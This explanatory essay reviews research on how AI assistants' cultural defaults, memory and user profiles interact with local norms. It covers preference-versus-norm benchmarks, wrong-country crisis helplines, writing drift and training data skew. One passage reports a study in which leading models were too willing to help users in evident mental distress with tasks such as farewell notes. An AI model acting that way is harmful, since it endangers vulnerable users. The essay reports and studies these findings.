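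At the start of a conversation, this judge preferred the answer written with the profile 50.2 percent of the time, so the profile made no difference on average. The figure fell to 41.2 percent when the prompt also included earlier turns of the conversation, and was 39.6 percent after four or more earlier turns.

A profile should matter less as a conversation reveals more about the user. For an ideal learner, its value would shrink towards zero but never become negative, because accurate extra information never makes such a learner's guesses worse on average. The judge would then prefer the answers written with a profile about half the time. A rate of around 40 percent suggests that the models used the profile badly, although some profile details may also have been wrong. Most of the models gave shorter answers when they had a profile, and those that shortened them more tended to do worse.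 GPT-5.5 didn't systematically shorten its answers, and it was the only model whose answers improved with a profile for every group of users.

Across all seven models, the judge preferred the profile-based answer more than 60 percent of the time for users who often criticised answers or gave a lot of both positive and negative feedback. It did so less than 40 percent of the time for users who gave little or no feedback, who made up about two thirds of the sample. An assistant also has less chance to learn about these users from their reactions.

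These results concern earlier turns in the same conversation, not memories from previous weeks, and all the users came from one Chinese service. The profile's "region" field doesn't describe customs. A profile that mentioned how the user treats guests might be far more useful for the note about wifi and shoes than one about their phone.

### Five days of advice

The trial by Akbulut and colleagues is closer to everyday use of memory. For five consecutive days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day talking with an assistant about their relationships, on topics such as setting boundaries and showing appreciation. The researchers randomly assigned them to an assistant that remembered nothing between sessions, one that received summaries of earlier sessions, or one that received a description based on a questionnaire.

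Participants' ratings of the assistant's competence, usefulness and closeness to them rose at about the same rate in all three groups. The two personalized groups noticed the personalization, and said much more often than the third group that the assistant knew about them. But they didn't find its responses any more appropriate, and after the first session they were less inclined to follow its advice. In the memory group, this can't have been a reaction to what the assistant remembered, because it had no earlier session to draw on. The researchers suggest that the instructions on how to personalize may have been the cause.

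The number of personal details that people shared rose fastest in the memory group, which gives an assistant more to learn from but somewhat reduces their privacy. Both the memory group and the group without personalization also became less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice, while the questionnaire group did not.

The trial wasn't designed to measure whether the assistant corrected its assumptions about users' customs, and users' ratings can't substitute for that measurement. Perceived usefulness rose even when the assistant forgot everything overnight, so if the trial had included only the memory group, a rise that was mostly due to familiarity would have looked like learning. Someone can also feel that an assistant knows them because it remembers their sister's name, while its advice is still based on the assumption that adult children owe their parents little. If they share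 that assumption or don't notice it, we can't tell from their ratings whether it fits their family.

None of these experiments tracked whether an assistant's answers moved closer to users' customs over repeated sessions. Hong and colleagues list longer-term memory and tests across cultures among the next steps for their benchmark. In a direct test, people in several countries could have an assistant draft the same kinds of notes and invitations every week, and researchers could count the customs they had to correct before sending them. A group using an assistant without memory would show how much of any improvement came from users learning to write better requests. The results would also give a rough estimate of the assistant's prior strength. If the gap due to its default halved after users gave it six relevant pieces of evidence, the assistant would be learning about as fast as an ideal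 learner with a *k* of 6.

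## Does learning a user's preferences replace knowing the local norm?

An assistant could learn everything about a user's preferences and still give him bad advice about local norms. Suppose it knows from hundreds of observations that he likes to keep his shoes on indoors, and he asks what to do when he goes to dinner at a colleague's home in Japan. The answer depends on what the colleague expects, because the norm governs how other people will judge him. More data about the user wouldn't help, since his own preference has little to do with what hosts in Japan expect.

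Let *v* be how much keeping his shoes on is worth to the guest, *p* the probability that the host would mind, and *c* what it would cost the guest if the host did. He should keep them on if

*v* > *p* × *c*

Personal data can reveal *v*, and perhaps *c* if he has shown how much he cares what others think of him, but it can't reveal *p*, the chance that a host would mind. If his preferences stay the same, with *v* at 1 and *c* at 2, he should keep his shoes on where 24 percent of hosts would mind, because *p* × *c* is 0.48, which is less than *v*. He should take them off where 90 percent would mind, because *p* × *c* is then 1.8, which is more than *v*.

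### Choices already contain norms

Even a record of what someone does at home reflects both taste and compliance with local norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Cristina Bicchieri's view that people prefer to follow a norm if they expect others to follow it and believe others think it ought to be followed. Their choices can change when those expectations do. Someone in Ohio who has always kept his shoes on indoors may like wearing them, or may never have had a host who minded.

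In a more extreme case from the same article, the anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that starving Ik hunter-gatherers hunted alone to avoid norms of reciprocity that would have required them to share their catch. A system that learned only from their choices would infer that they liked hunting alone. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues more generally that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so a preference is evidence about those things but a poor substitute for them.

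An assistant also gets its feedback from the user rather than from the people who would object if it broke a local norm. People teach each other norms partly through what Leibo and colleagues call sanctions, the words and actions that convey approval or disapproval. When an assistant drafts an email, the user approves it before the recipient has read it. If the recipient finds it rude, the assistant will probably never find out, and its memory will record that the user was satisfied.

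### Jokes for the tax office

Assistants have trouble setting aside a user's preferences even when the local norm is obvious. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models a memory of a user who liked, for instance, emojis, a humorous tone or the nickname "Rambo". The models then wrote on the user's behalf to recipients such as a tax agent or a loan officer. GPT-5.2 applied 41 percent of the preferences that human annotators had marked as unsuitable for the recipient, and Gemini 3 Pro applied 86 percent. All ten models could recall every preference when asked, so forgetting wasn't the problem.

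Telling the models to leave out unsuitable preferences cut these rates to 22 and 13 percent, with little loss of the suitable ones. So the models could often identify the norm but didn't apply it without a reminder. These cases were easy, though, because Yoon and colleagues excluded any on which cultures might disagree. A model needs no special knowledge to tell that a Rambo reference is inappropriate for a loan officer.

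Newer models have a similar problem. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested eight, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 1,227 pairs of situations. The user's preference and request were the same in both situations, but the preference suited only one. In the other, the user might be with different people, or the recommendation might be for somebody else. The models used the preference in both situations in 71 to 92 percent of pairs, and got both answers right in only 4 to 18 percent. Some pairs depended on money or time rather than other people's expectations, and the scoring excluded answers that covered both possibilities without choosing, though a user might have found some of them sensible.

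### Putting norm and preference in conflict

In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) stated both the norm and the preference in the prompt and made models choose between them. Their framework, PACT (Personal-Preference and Cultural-Norm Trade-off), uses two existing collections. It takes 2,633 etiquette scenarios covering 75 countries from one, and 4,007 customs covering 149 countries from the other, which is based on Wikipedia.

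For each norm, GPT-4o wrote a conflicting preference based on convenience, habit or personal values and style. For example, an Indian custom of waiting for the host before eating conflicts with a preference to "start while the food is still hot". Four annotators checked a sample of 200 and found 96 percent of the preferences plausible. This suggests that few contain obvious errors, but it doesn't show that people in the relevant countries have these preferences, or have them often.

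Each scenario has an actor, who must decide what to do, and a receiver, whose country sets the norm. The researchers varied both people's age and gender, and whether the actor came from the receiver's country, a nearby one or a distant one, which produced 318,720 cases. They also varied whether only the actor, only the receiver or both preferred the personal option.

The table shows how often six fairly small models allowed the preference, and whether instruction tuning (post-training that teaches a model to follow requests) made them allow it more or less often.

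| Model | Wikipedia-based customs (%) | Etiquette scenarios (%) | Effect of instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34 | 45 | Strongly towards preference |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 28 | 28 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek 7B | 24 | 2 | Towards the norm |
| Qwen 3 4B | 13 | 8 | Slightly towards preference |
| OLMo 2 7B | 3 | 21 | Towards the norm |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 1 | Most strongly towards the norm |

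Borah and colleagues call Llama and GPT permissive, but in these figures both models' answers still followed the norm most of the time. The levels depend heavily on the set-up. DeepSeek and OLMo swap places between the two collections, GPT's share is about 36 percent elsewhere in the paper, and Llama's exceeds 70 percent in a test of demographic details. The only findings that seem reliable are the extremes, that Mistral almost never allows a preference and that Llama and GPT do so fairly often.

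The researchers suggest that training for helpfulness may have taught Llama to treat a stated preference as a legitimate goal. That is possible, but OLMo's developers also trained it on preferences between answers, and it became less accommodating. A developer can't assume that post-training will make a model more accommodating, and would have to compare the model before and after.

These results differ from the ones about emails, where models applied preferences far too readily, probably because PACT's prompt states the norm, whereas a model writing to a loan officer has to think of it unaided. Mistral 7B applied 38 percent of the unsuitable preferences in Yoon and colleagues' study, but allowed only about 1 percent of preferences in PACT. This explanation is only a conjecture, since the tasks differ in other ways too, but it also fits the large effect of the reminder about unsuitable preferences.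 PACT therefore tests how models weigh a norm they have just read, but not whether they already know it, as a real assistant would also need to.

The models' weighing was often crude. In a further test, larger models allowed the personal option in 2 percent of cases when only the actor wanted it, 9 percent when only the receiver did and 26 percent when both did. In about three quarters of the last group, they enforced a custom that neither person wanted. Enforcing the custom can be right if other people are watching, as at a wedding, but *p* is close to zero if host and guest are alone and both would rather keep their shoes on.

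The six smaller models' answers also varied little with how much the preference mattered to the actor. They allowed 23.5 percent of preferences that involved serious concerns such as health, safety or privacy, and 24.4 percent of those about minor convenience. Keywords determined the groups, so the sorting was rough. Still, a guest who keeps his shoes on because of a bad back should get more latitude than one who finds it inconvenient to untie them.

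### What people say about the same conflicts

Borah and colleagues also surveyed 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, using 63 of the scenarios. Participants said what they would do themselves and what most people would consider appropriate.

A person's own preference can differ sharply from the local norm. In one scenario, a Brazilian host offers coffee to a guest who would rather avoid caffeine late in the day. Among the Brazilians who judged it, 80 percent said most people would consider it appropriate to accept, but only 20 percent would have accepted. These percentages probably come from a handful of people, but they illustrate why an assistant needs both kinds of information. If it knew only the user's preference, it wouldn't know that refusing may disappoint the host, and if it knew only the norm, it would recommend accepting coffee that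 most of these participants would have declined.

People chose the personal option more often in cases set in their own country (34 percent) than in nearby countries (26 percent) or distant ones (21 percent). They also agreed with each other least about their own country, where an average of about 80 percent picked the more common answer, compared with 88 to 91 percent for other countries.

Borah and colleagues suggest that familiarity makes a norm seem more negotiable, because locals know when a host will waive a custom while visitors know only the rule. Alternatively, the locals may have known that the scenario overstated the custom, or the groups judging foreign countries may have been smaller, which by itself tends to raise the share choosing the more common answer.

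The models showed the opposite pattern. They were strictest when actor and receiver came from the same country, allowing the preference in about 12 percent of cases, and more lenient when the actor came from elsewhere, allowing it in up to about 17 percent. That makes sense if the issue is blame, because a host will forgive a foreigner's mistake more easily than a neighbour's. But locals who knowingly skip a custom aren't making a mistake, and the models seem to rarely allow them to do so.

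Models were also poor at recognising which scenarios divided people. The researchers had each model answer repeatedly as different personas and checked whether its answers varied more on the scenarios where participants disagreed. The best correlation, for GPT, was 0.24. Each scenario had few participants, so the measure of human disagreement is noisy and the true correlation could be somewhat higher. A model that misses such disagreement will present a contested custom as if it were generally accepted.

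Describing the participant's country and demographic group to the model did not reliably help, much as in the persona studies described earlier. The researchers measured the average gap between the share of people who followed the norm and the share of model answers that did. With a persona, the gap shrank from 0.28 to 0.22 for OLMo and from 0.19 to 0.15 for Qwen, but grew from 0.09 to 0.13 for DeepSeek. It also grew slightly for Llama and Mistral. For GPT, the paper's text reports a slight worsening, but its table shows an improvement.

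### Should the host's country change the advice?

Borah and colleagues put the effect of country on the models' choices at 7.8 percentage points, compared with 1 for age and 0.7 for gender. The comparison is somewhat uneven because there were well over a hundred countries but only two age groups and two genders, which left more room for a large spread among countries. Which model someone used had a larger effect than country, age or gender.

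Models allowed preferences more often in Western and Latin American settings, and held to the norm more often in most of Asia and the Middle East. Llama allowed preferences most often for Australia, Brazil, New Zealand, Canada and the United States, and least often for Bangladesh, South Sudan, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and Saudi Arabia.

This pattern could be accurate if people in the second group of countries really mind departures more. Gelfand (2011), in *Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures*, asked people in 33 nations, among other things, whether others strongly disapprove when someone acts inappropriately. Pakistan was among the tightest nations and Brazil among the loosest, which is consistent with Llama's choices. In a tight society, *p* and *c* may both be higher, and a visitor would do well to follow the custom.

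But only about 13 percent of the variation in those answers lay between nations, in line with the earlier estimates for everyday norms, so a strict national average is weak evidence about a particular host. Strictness also varies by behaviour. Eriksson and colleagues found that societies that put the individual first tend to be less tolerant of inconsiderate behaviour, so a model that treated talking during a film as more acceptable in Sweden would have the difference backwards.

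The regional pattern may also come partly from the scenarios. PACT pairs each country with its own customs, so a case set in Afghanistan might be about covering one's hair, while one set in the United States might be about how much to tip. A model with no bias toward either country could reasonably be stricter about covering hair than about tipping. To isolate the effect of the country, researchers would have to test the same custom, such as taking off shoes, in several countries where it is equally common.

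A false pattern mainly harms locals. A woman in Dhaka who asks whether she can skip a formality at her cousin's house may hear that custom requires it, while a woman in Sydney who asks a similar question hears that it's up to her. If the first woman's relatives skip it all the time, the assistant is denying her a freedom that people around her take for granted. The survey can't show how often this happens, because India was the only participating country from the regions where models were strictest. The prompts were also in English, which may lose local ways of signalling that a rule is flexible. They treated each country as having one culture, although even neighbouring families may follow different customs.

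PACT gives models only two options, which leaves out much of what a good adviser would suggest. In one of Borah and colleagues' examples, a guest wants to keep his shoes on in a Japanese home, and the models could only tell him to take them off or leave them on. A friend who knew Japan might tell him to bring clean indoor shoes and ask the host at the door.

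## Who bears the cost before the assistant has adapted?

When an assistant's default is wrong, some people act on its bad advice, and some spend time correcting it. Others disclose personal details so that the assistant will understand them, or stop correcting it and gradually write more like it does. These harms often fall on different people, and researchers have measured some of them much better than others.

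### A helpline in the wrong country

Advice meant for another country does the most harm when the user has no time to check it. Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* describes a test in which Wojciech Pichowicz and colleagues sent chatbots increasingly alarming messages, as if from someone at risk of suicide. Scienceline reports that 23 of the 29 chatbots suggested emergency care, but 18 of those 23 first gave phone numbers for another country. Pichowicz told Science in Poland that many apps listed American numbers when the user hadn't given a location. Even after the user named a country, only slightly more than half gave the correct local number.

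An American in crisis would have received a working number by default, while someone in Poland or India might have called one that didn't connect. The assistant wouldn't have learned from the mistake, because a person in crisis is unlikely to come back and report it.

Better-known products have done better. A reporter for The Verge in London found that ChatGPT and Gemini gave accurate British crisis lines without being asked, and switched to the right numbers when the reporter's internet connection appeared to come from another country. This was one person's test, but it suggests the apps inferred the user's location from the connection.

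Without the user's country, a model can revert to American defaults. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025) gave five models only the messages of users outside the United States, and the answers often included American crisis contacts. A model can't determine the country if it receives only a message, but it can ask or point to an international directory. *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework* describes an app called Ash that sends users to such a directory, where they choose their country. Another app, Youper, offered links that didn't respond or that led to Wikipedia's list of crisis lines.

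A country label works unusually well for choosing a crisis line because everyone in a country can use the same number. The assistant needs the user's location and an up-to-date list, but doesn't have to learn anything about the user's preferences.

### Writing with someone else's suggestions

Most costs are smaller and build up over many ordinary tasks. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment in which 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote four short texts in English. Three were about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and the fourth was an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned participants to write alone or with suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed. The model received the topic but not the writer's country.

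| | Indian writers | American writers |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per text, writing alone | 278 seconds | 232 seconds |
| Average time per text, with suggestions | 180 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Suggestions accepted | 25% | 19% |
| Share of the final text that came from suggestions | 53% | 42% |
| Texts in which the writer changed an accepted suggestion | 63.5% | 59.4% |

The suggestions saved Indian writers 99 seconds per text and Americans 71, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Agarwal and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the suggestions helped Americans more, because Indians scored lower on a different measure, writing speed divided by the number of suggestions accepted. If two people write equally fast but one accepts four suggestions and the other six, the second person's score is a third lower.

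The evidence that Indians had to make more corrections is also weak. The paper reports a highly significant difference between 63.5 and 59.4 percent, but the test treated 100 random resamplings of the same texts as new data. The figures varied enough between resamplings that a gap of 4 points could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that a culturally distant default takes more time to correct. It may still require more attention, which the experiment didn't measure.

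The evidence for drift is stronger. Agarwal and colleagues scored the similarity of texts on the same topic, with 1 as the maximum. The average similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 when both groups wrote alone to 0.54 when both had suggestions. With suggestions, Indians' writing moved 0.22 standard deviations towards Americans' unassisted writing, and Americans' writing moved 0.12 towards Indians' unassisted writing. Both shifts are small, and texts also became more alike within each country, as one would expect when the same model has written about half of them.

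The researchers also trained a simple program to tell whether an Indian or an American had written a text. Its accuracy fell from 91 percent for unassisted texts to 84 percent for assisted ones. For the leave emails alone, it fell from 83 to 60 percent, barely above the 55 percent it would have scored by always guessing "Indian". The emails don't mention festivals or dishes that would reveal the writer's nationality, so the suggestions must have changed something subtler. Better grammar probably doesn't explain the drop, because the suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups.

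The other texts sometimes lacked details that only their writers could have supplied. One Indian participant who wrote about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family. A text written with suggestions mentioned lights, sweets, new clothes and gifts, which would suit many festivals. The first festival the model suggested was always Christmas, and the first food was always pizza or sushi. None of the 24 Indians who wrote without suggestions chose sushi as their favourite food, but it appeared in three of the 36 texts that Indians wrote with suggestions. These numbers are too small to show that the suggestions changed anyone's choice.

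Kumar and Mhatre (2025), in *UnWEIRDing LLM Entity Recommendations*, measured how far such suggestions lean towards particular countries. They were also concerned with tools that complete people's sentences, but tested them indirectly, by asking ten models to name three examples of each of 44 kinds of thing, such as people, products and buildings. They then scored how WEIRD the examples' countries of origin were. The models averaged 79.8 percent without further instructions and 52.5 percent with the most effective prompt, which asked for diverse examples and told the model to think about avoiding bias.

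A user who asks only once may see less variety than this, because Kumar and Mhatre scored only the least WEIRD of three attempts. For products, the figure was 100 percent by default and 90 percent with the most effective prompt. Much of the variety that the prompts added came from India and China, which doesn't help a user in Ghana much. But Kumar and Mhatre didn't compare the results with people's answers. Someone in Mumbai asked to name three phones may well start with an iPhone, so a high score doesn't by itself show that the examples are wrong for the user.

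### When people keep a draft that isn't their style

Longer drafts leave less of the user's own style. Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, studied 86 Japanese and 89 American workers, who wrote in their own languages. Each wrote one email to an imagined boss without help. For two more emails, they could call up a draft and edit or ignore it. One draft was direct, and the other was indirect and apologetic. The researchers counted phrases such as apologies and polite requests per 100 words. These phrases were more common in unassisted Japanese emails than in unassisted American ones.

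The direct draft lowered the Japanese participants' count by an average of 3.7 phrases per 100 words compared with the email they wrote alone, while the apologetic draft raised it by only 0.2. For Americans, the apologetic draft raised the count by 4.9, and the direct one lowered it by 0.5. So the drift can go in either direction, and a model with Japanese defaults would change how Americans write.

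The drafts that suited people least changed their emails most, mainly because hardly anyone rewrote the drafts. On average, 87 to 95 percent of the words in the final emails came from the draft. Japanese participants kept slightly less of the direct draft than of the apologetic one (87 versus 90 percent), while Americans kept about the same share of both.

The statistical analysis suggests that participants kept little of their own style when they started from a draft. If one person used one more of these phrases per 100 words than another when writing alone, the difference shrank to about 0.07 when both started from the same draft. This probably overstates the loss, since one unassisted email is a noisy measure of a person's style, and participants had less at stake than they would with a real boss.

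The experiment also overstates how often a Japanese user would face this problem. The researchers picked the pairs of drafts that differed most. When prompted in Japanese, all three models behind the drafts (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) wrote substantially more indirectly and apologetically than when prompted in English. Someone who asks in Japanese would therefore usually start from a more suitable draft than the direct one in the experiment.

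Nobody measured how bosses would have reacted to the emails. A Japanese employee who sends one that is too blunt might damage a working relationship, while an American who apologises too much may only seem a little odd. Sakai and colleagues suggest that the Japanese participants edited the unsuitable draft more because of this difference in risk. If so, the people whom a bad default could harm most also do more work to correct it.

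### Accepted drafts look like agreement

An assistant that learns from what people send can mistake its own draft for their preference. Suppose it assumes at first that a user likes blunt emails, and treats every email the user sends as evidence of how they like to write. If they keep a share *a* of the draft's style each time, the email reveals only the remaining 1 − *a* of the gap between the assistant's estimate and their real preference. With a prior strength of *k*, the *n*th email changes the gap as follows:

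new gap = old gap × (1 − (1 − *a*) / (*k* + *n*))

If the user rewrites everything, *a* is 0, and the gap shrinks as fast as in the earlier updating formula. For a prior strength of 4, the gap that remains is:

| Share of the draft's style that the user keeps | After 12 emails | After 100 emails |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 4% |
| Half | 51% | 20% |
| 90 percent | 88% | 73% |

Someone who keeps 90 percent of the style would have to send more than 4,000 emails to halve the gap. Meanwhile, the assistant would become more confident, because it would count each email as another observation. It could learn much faster from the user's edits, if the user made any.

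People who are busy, unsure of their writing or working in a second language have good reasons to leave a draft alone. Their unedited drafts then make the default look more popular than it is. Agarwal and colleagues warn of a similar loop on a larger scale, in which people publish text shaped by Western suggestions and developers train later models on it. Their experiment shows how this loop could start, but they didn't measure whether it is happening.

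A user may also accept the blunt draft because they find it works better than their usual style. The record of what they sent would look the same if they had given up correcting it.

### Paying with personal information

People can help the assistant adapt faster by telling it about themselves, but those who differ from the default have more to tell. Someone who fasts during Ramadan has to say so or correct the meal plan, while someone who eats lunch every day of the year gets a suitable plan without mentioning religion. The same goes for a user who lives with their parents-in-law or won't drink alcohol at a work party. This disclosure can be risky where religion or family background is sensitive.

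For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), Zhang, Ma and colleagues interviewed 18 Chinese users aged 19 to 27 about assistants with memory. They liked not having to repeat themselves, and one thought a familiar assistant could bring "a sense of closeness". But they worried about leaks, profiling and attempts to persuade them. Some withheld or disguised personal details, and some refused to use memory.

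Disguising a detail can be worse for personalization than withholding it. If a user in Chengdu claims to live in Shanghai, the assistant may confidently give advice for the wrong city. If the user had withheld the city, the assistant would only have fallen back on its default.

Several participants also misunderstood what they were agreeing to. Some thought the assistant remembered things only within one conversation, while others thought that what they wrote went into the model's training data. The first group might disclose more than they would if they understood how the assistant's memory worked. The interviews included only 18 participants, all young and mostly well educated, so they can't show how common these misunderstandings or the other reported behaviors are. The researchers also didn't measure how much worse the advice became for those who held back.

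### People who never get past the cold start

The assistant's initial poor fit looks temporary only for people who use it enough for their data to accumulate. For occasional users, it may last years. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,641 people in the United States and six Western European countries about using chatbots for emotional support. Among those who used them this way, 34.0 percent did so only occasionally and 31.5 percent at least weekly. With a prior strength of 4, someone who makes one relevant request a month would need four months to halve the gap and three years to reduce it to a tenth.

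Users in this survey were more often aged 25 to 44, highly educated and of higher social status than non-users. If the same is true of other uses, better-off people will supply most of the data that assistants learn from. That is a guess, because the survey covered only one kind of use in seven rich countries.

For people who have no account or turn memory off, the assistant returns to its default in every conversation. If the loss from each poor answer grows with the square of the gap, as in the earlier calculation, the wrong default would cause someone whose assistant never learns more than twenty times as much loss over 100 relevant requests as someone whose assistant learns with a prior strength of 4. People without memory can reduce this loss by restating their preferences each time, which takes effort, or they can accept the default.

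More data won't help an assistant adapt to people who share a phone if it treats them as one person. If a grandmother wants formal greetings in 90 percent of her messages and her grandson wants them in 10 percent of his, the assistant will settle on about 50 percent, which suits neither. The number of people in this position is hard to estimate. *Towards culturally-appropriate AI for health in the majority world* (Peters, Espinoza and colleagues, 2026) gives figures of 123 mobile lines per 100 inhabitants in Peru and 144 in Argentina, but some people have several lines, so these averages don't mean that everyone has their own phone.

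Speakers of poorly served languages can get worse answers even after years of history with an assistant. Peters and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT's answers to health questions were significantly poorer in Chinese and Hindi than in English or Spanish. They also cite an analysis of more than 1,800 training datasets in which creators in Africa and South America supplied less than 0.2 percent of the content.

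Even when a chatbot searches for current information, it may rely on English sources. Stanford HAI describes an audit of six commercial chatbots that included news questions in Hindi. For these questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any other site. One model answered that 10 percent of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, based on an English industry website, but the BBC Hindi article behind the question gave 7 percent. A Hindi speaker may not notice such an error, because the answer is in Hindi.

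Switching to English can help, as it did for questions about daily life in Morocco in the earlier competition, but only for people who know English well enough. Models' estimates of everyday norms also tend to fit less developed societies worse, so some users may get both a worse default and fewer chances to correct it. No study described here has followed such users over time to see whether the two problems add to each other.

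### Costs that don't depend on culture

Whether an answer is good often doesn't depend on the user's country. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* cites a study in which only 4 percent of chatbots' answers to suicide-related questions contained evidence-based prevention advice. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), the nonprofit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users in mental distress. Transluce found that leading models had become far less likely to encourage suicide, but that most were still too willing to help with tasks such as farewell notes when the user's distress should have been apparent. Putting the right country in the user's profile would not fix either problem.

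Some users also prefer the default to their local norm. Of the 24 Indians in the writing experiment who worked without suggestions, 11 chose a public figure who wasn't Indian and three named Christmas as their favourite festival. An assistant that suggested only Indian celebrities would have been wrong for nearly half of them. Sometimes the default suits the recipient better than the writer's own custom. For example, an engineer in Pune writing to a client in Texas may want the email to sound American.

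Other users differ from the default for personal reasons. The simulated user who disagreed with nearly everyone else in the preference-learning experiment, for example, had no nationality. In Amat-Lefort and colleagues' survey of seven Western countries, differences between countries accounted for only 4 to 6 percent of the variation in how much people trusted chatbots for emotional support, used them and saw benefits in them, after the researchers allowed for factors such as age and social status. Countries worldwide would probably differ more, and attitudes to chatbots aren't customs, but the figure is close to the low end of the earlier estimate for everyday norms.

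The email experiment leads to a similar conclusion. Once Sakai and colleagues accounted for how people wrote on their own, being Japanese rather than American changed the average shift by only about one phrase per 100 words. An American who apologises a lot would therefore lose much of that style by using a direct draft, as a typical Japanese participant did. Labelling this person "United States" would only make the assistant more confident in the wrong draft.

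## Where does the skew enter, and what can developers change?

To fix a wrong default, a developer first has to find out how it arose. The relevant custom may be missing from the training text, raters may have preferred answers that left it out, or the model may have learned it but not apply it. More training text helps in the first case but does little if the model has already learned the custom.

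### The text a model learns from

Much of the text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has copied web pages since 2008 and gives the archive away. Common Crawl cites a Mozilla Foundation study of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023, which found that at least 64 percent used filtered versions of Common Crawl's data.

English dominates the web. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* gives it 49.5 percent of websites in August 2026, followed by Spanish with 6.0 percent and German with 5.9. Many widely spoken languages barely appear. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated report, uses Common Crawl's statistics for an August 2026 crawl, in which Gujarati was the main language of 0.0127 percent of pages and Amharic of 0.0046 percent. About 65 million people speak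 Gujarati natively, or 0.8 percent of the world, so its share of pages is about a sixtieth of its native speakers' share of the world's population. For Amharic, the figure is about a ninetieth. The title's figure of 1.7 billion is much less certain, because the report gives sourced speaker numbers for only seven of the 122 languages it counts.

These shares only roughly indicate whose customs appear in a model's training data. An English page may describe a home in Lagos, for example. Developers also filter the crawl and add other text before training.

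Common Crawl has asked speakers of other languages to submit addresses of websites to copy. By September 2025, it had received contributions from 67 people and added over 4,700 addresses. Each address can lead the crawler to many more pages, but a typical crawl contains over two billion. The crawler also can't find customs that nobody has written down. Developers could pay people to describe what they do at home. The researchers who created the test of everyday knowledge in the competition described earlier similarly asked local people for answers.

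Developers can also give scarce text more weight, though this may not change the default. In an earlier example, 4 percent of the notes to guests in the training text came from societies where most hosts ask guests to take off their shoes, and about 27 percent of all the notes contained the request. Counting each of those scarce notes ten times raises the share with the request to 43 percent, but a model that writes the most likely note still leaves it out. Counting them sixteen times raises the share to just over half, and the model then includes the request for every host, even those in Ohio. Extra weight can help the model learn the custom, but the model still needs some sign of where the user lives.

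### The people who rate the answers

Companies publish little about the raters behind their commercial assistants, so the clearest evidence comes from public data sets. In 2022, Anthropic released HH, a set of English-only comparisons made by 115 raters for training helpful and harmless assistants.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) wanted to include more kinds of people in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, so in late 2023 they recruited 1,500 participants born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website for paid studies. The participants chose their own topics, talked with 21 models and rated the answers. The researchers matched their British and American samples to census figures, and set quotas elsewhere so that Europeans wouldn't crowd out people from other regions. But everyone had to speak English, and the researchers acknowledge that the sample still skews white, Western and educated.

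Researchers at Meta later collected a larger set, called Community Alignment, from raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, compare it with the older sets:

| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
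| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Typical comparisons per rater | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Raters in samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | None | 473 | 2,215 |

Community Alignment covers many more languages than PRISM and has more data per person, but PRISM includes people from many more countries. Community Alignment has no raters from Africa, the Middle East or East Asia, so it can't supply the preferences of hosts in Ankara or Tokyo.

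A wide range of raters also helps little if the answers they compare are all alike. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model only writes secular answers, no rater can choose a religious one, and the ratings won't show that anybody wanted it.

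To see how much variety models offer, the researchers had YouGov survey nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the same five countries. Each person chose among four answers to each of 20 everyday requests. The researchers had selected three of the four to differ in the values they expressed, such as tradition or secular reason. They then had 21 models answer the same requests freely. In every country, people's preferences centred on the balanced answers and spread in all directions. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular and self-expression values. Only 41 percent of people's scores matched or exceeded the models' lowest scores on both dimensions.

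The spread among people is probably exaggerated. Each person made only about 14 choices that counted towards the two dimensions, so even people without consistent leanings would have scattered widely by chance. But chance can't explain why the models all leaned the same way. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models moved towards traditional values in Hindi.

Developers usually get several answers for raters by running a model repeatedly with some randomness. On average, only 15 percent of the resulting sets of four answers contained one with traditional values, and 30 percent contained one that put security first. Asking a model instead to write four answers at once, with diverse values, raised these figures to 60 and 53 percent.

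The change had a large effect on training. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o stand in for a rater who consistently favoured one set of values, such as traditional ones, and trained models on its choices. When GPT-4o chose among ordinary answers, even ones from 21 different models, the trained models expressed those values hardly more than before. When the answers were deliberately varied, GPT-4o judged that the trained models expressed those values better than the original models in about 70 to 90 percent of comparisons. But GPT-4o both made the choices and judged the results, so the experiment doesn't show that a person with traditional values would be satisfied.

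Asking for diverse values may also miss customs. For example, four notes to weekend guests could differ in warmth, formality and religious feeling and still not mention shoes. To learn whether raters want a line about shoes, a developer would have to show them notes with and without it and record who chose which. Community Alignment allows this kind of analysis because at least ten people judged each of 2,582 requests and the dataset records which rater made each choice.

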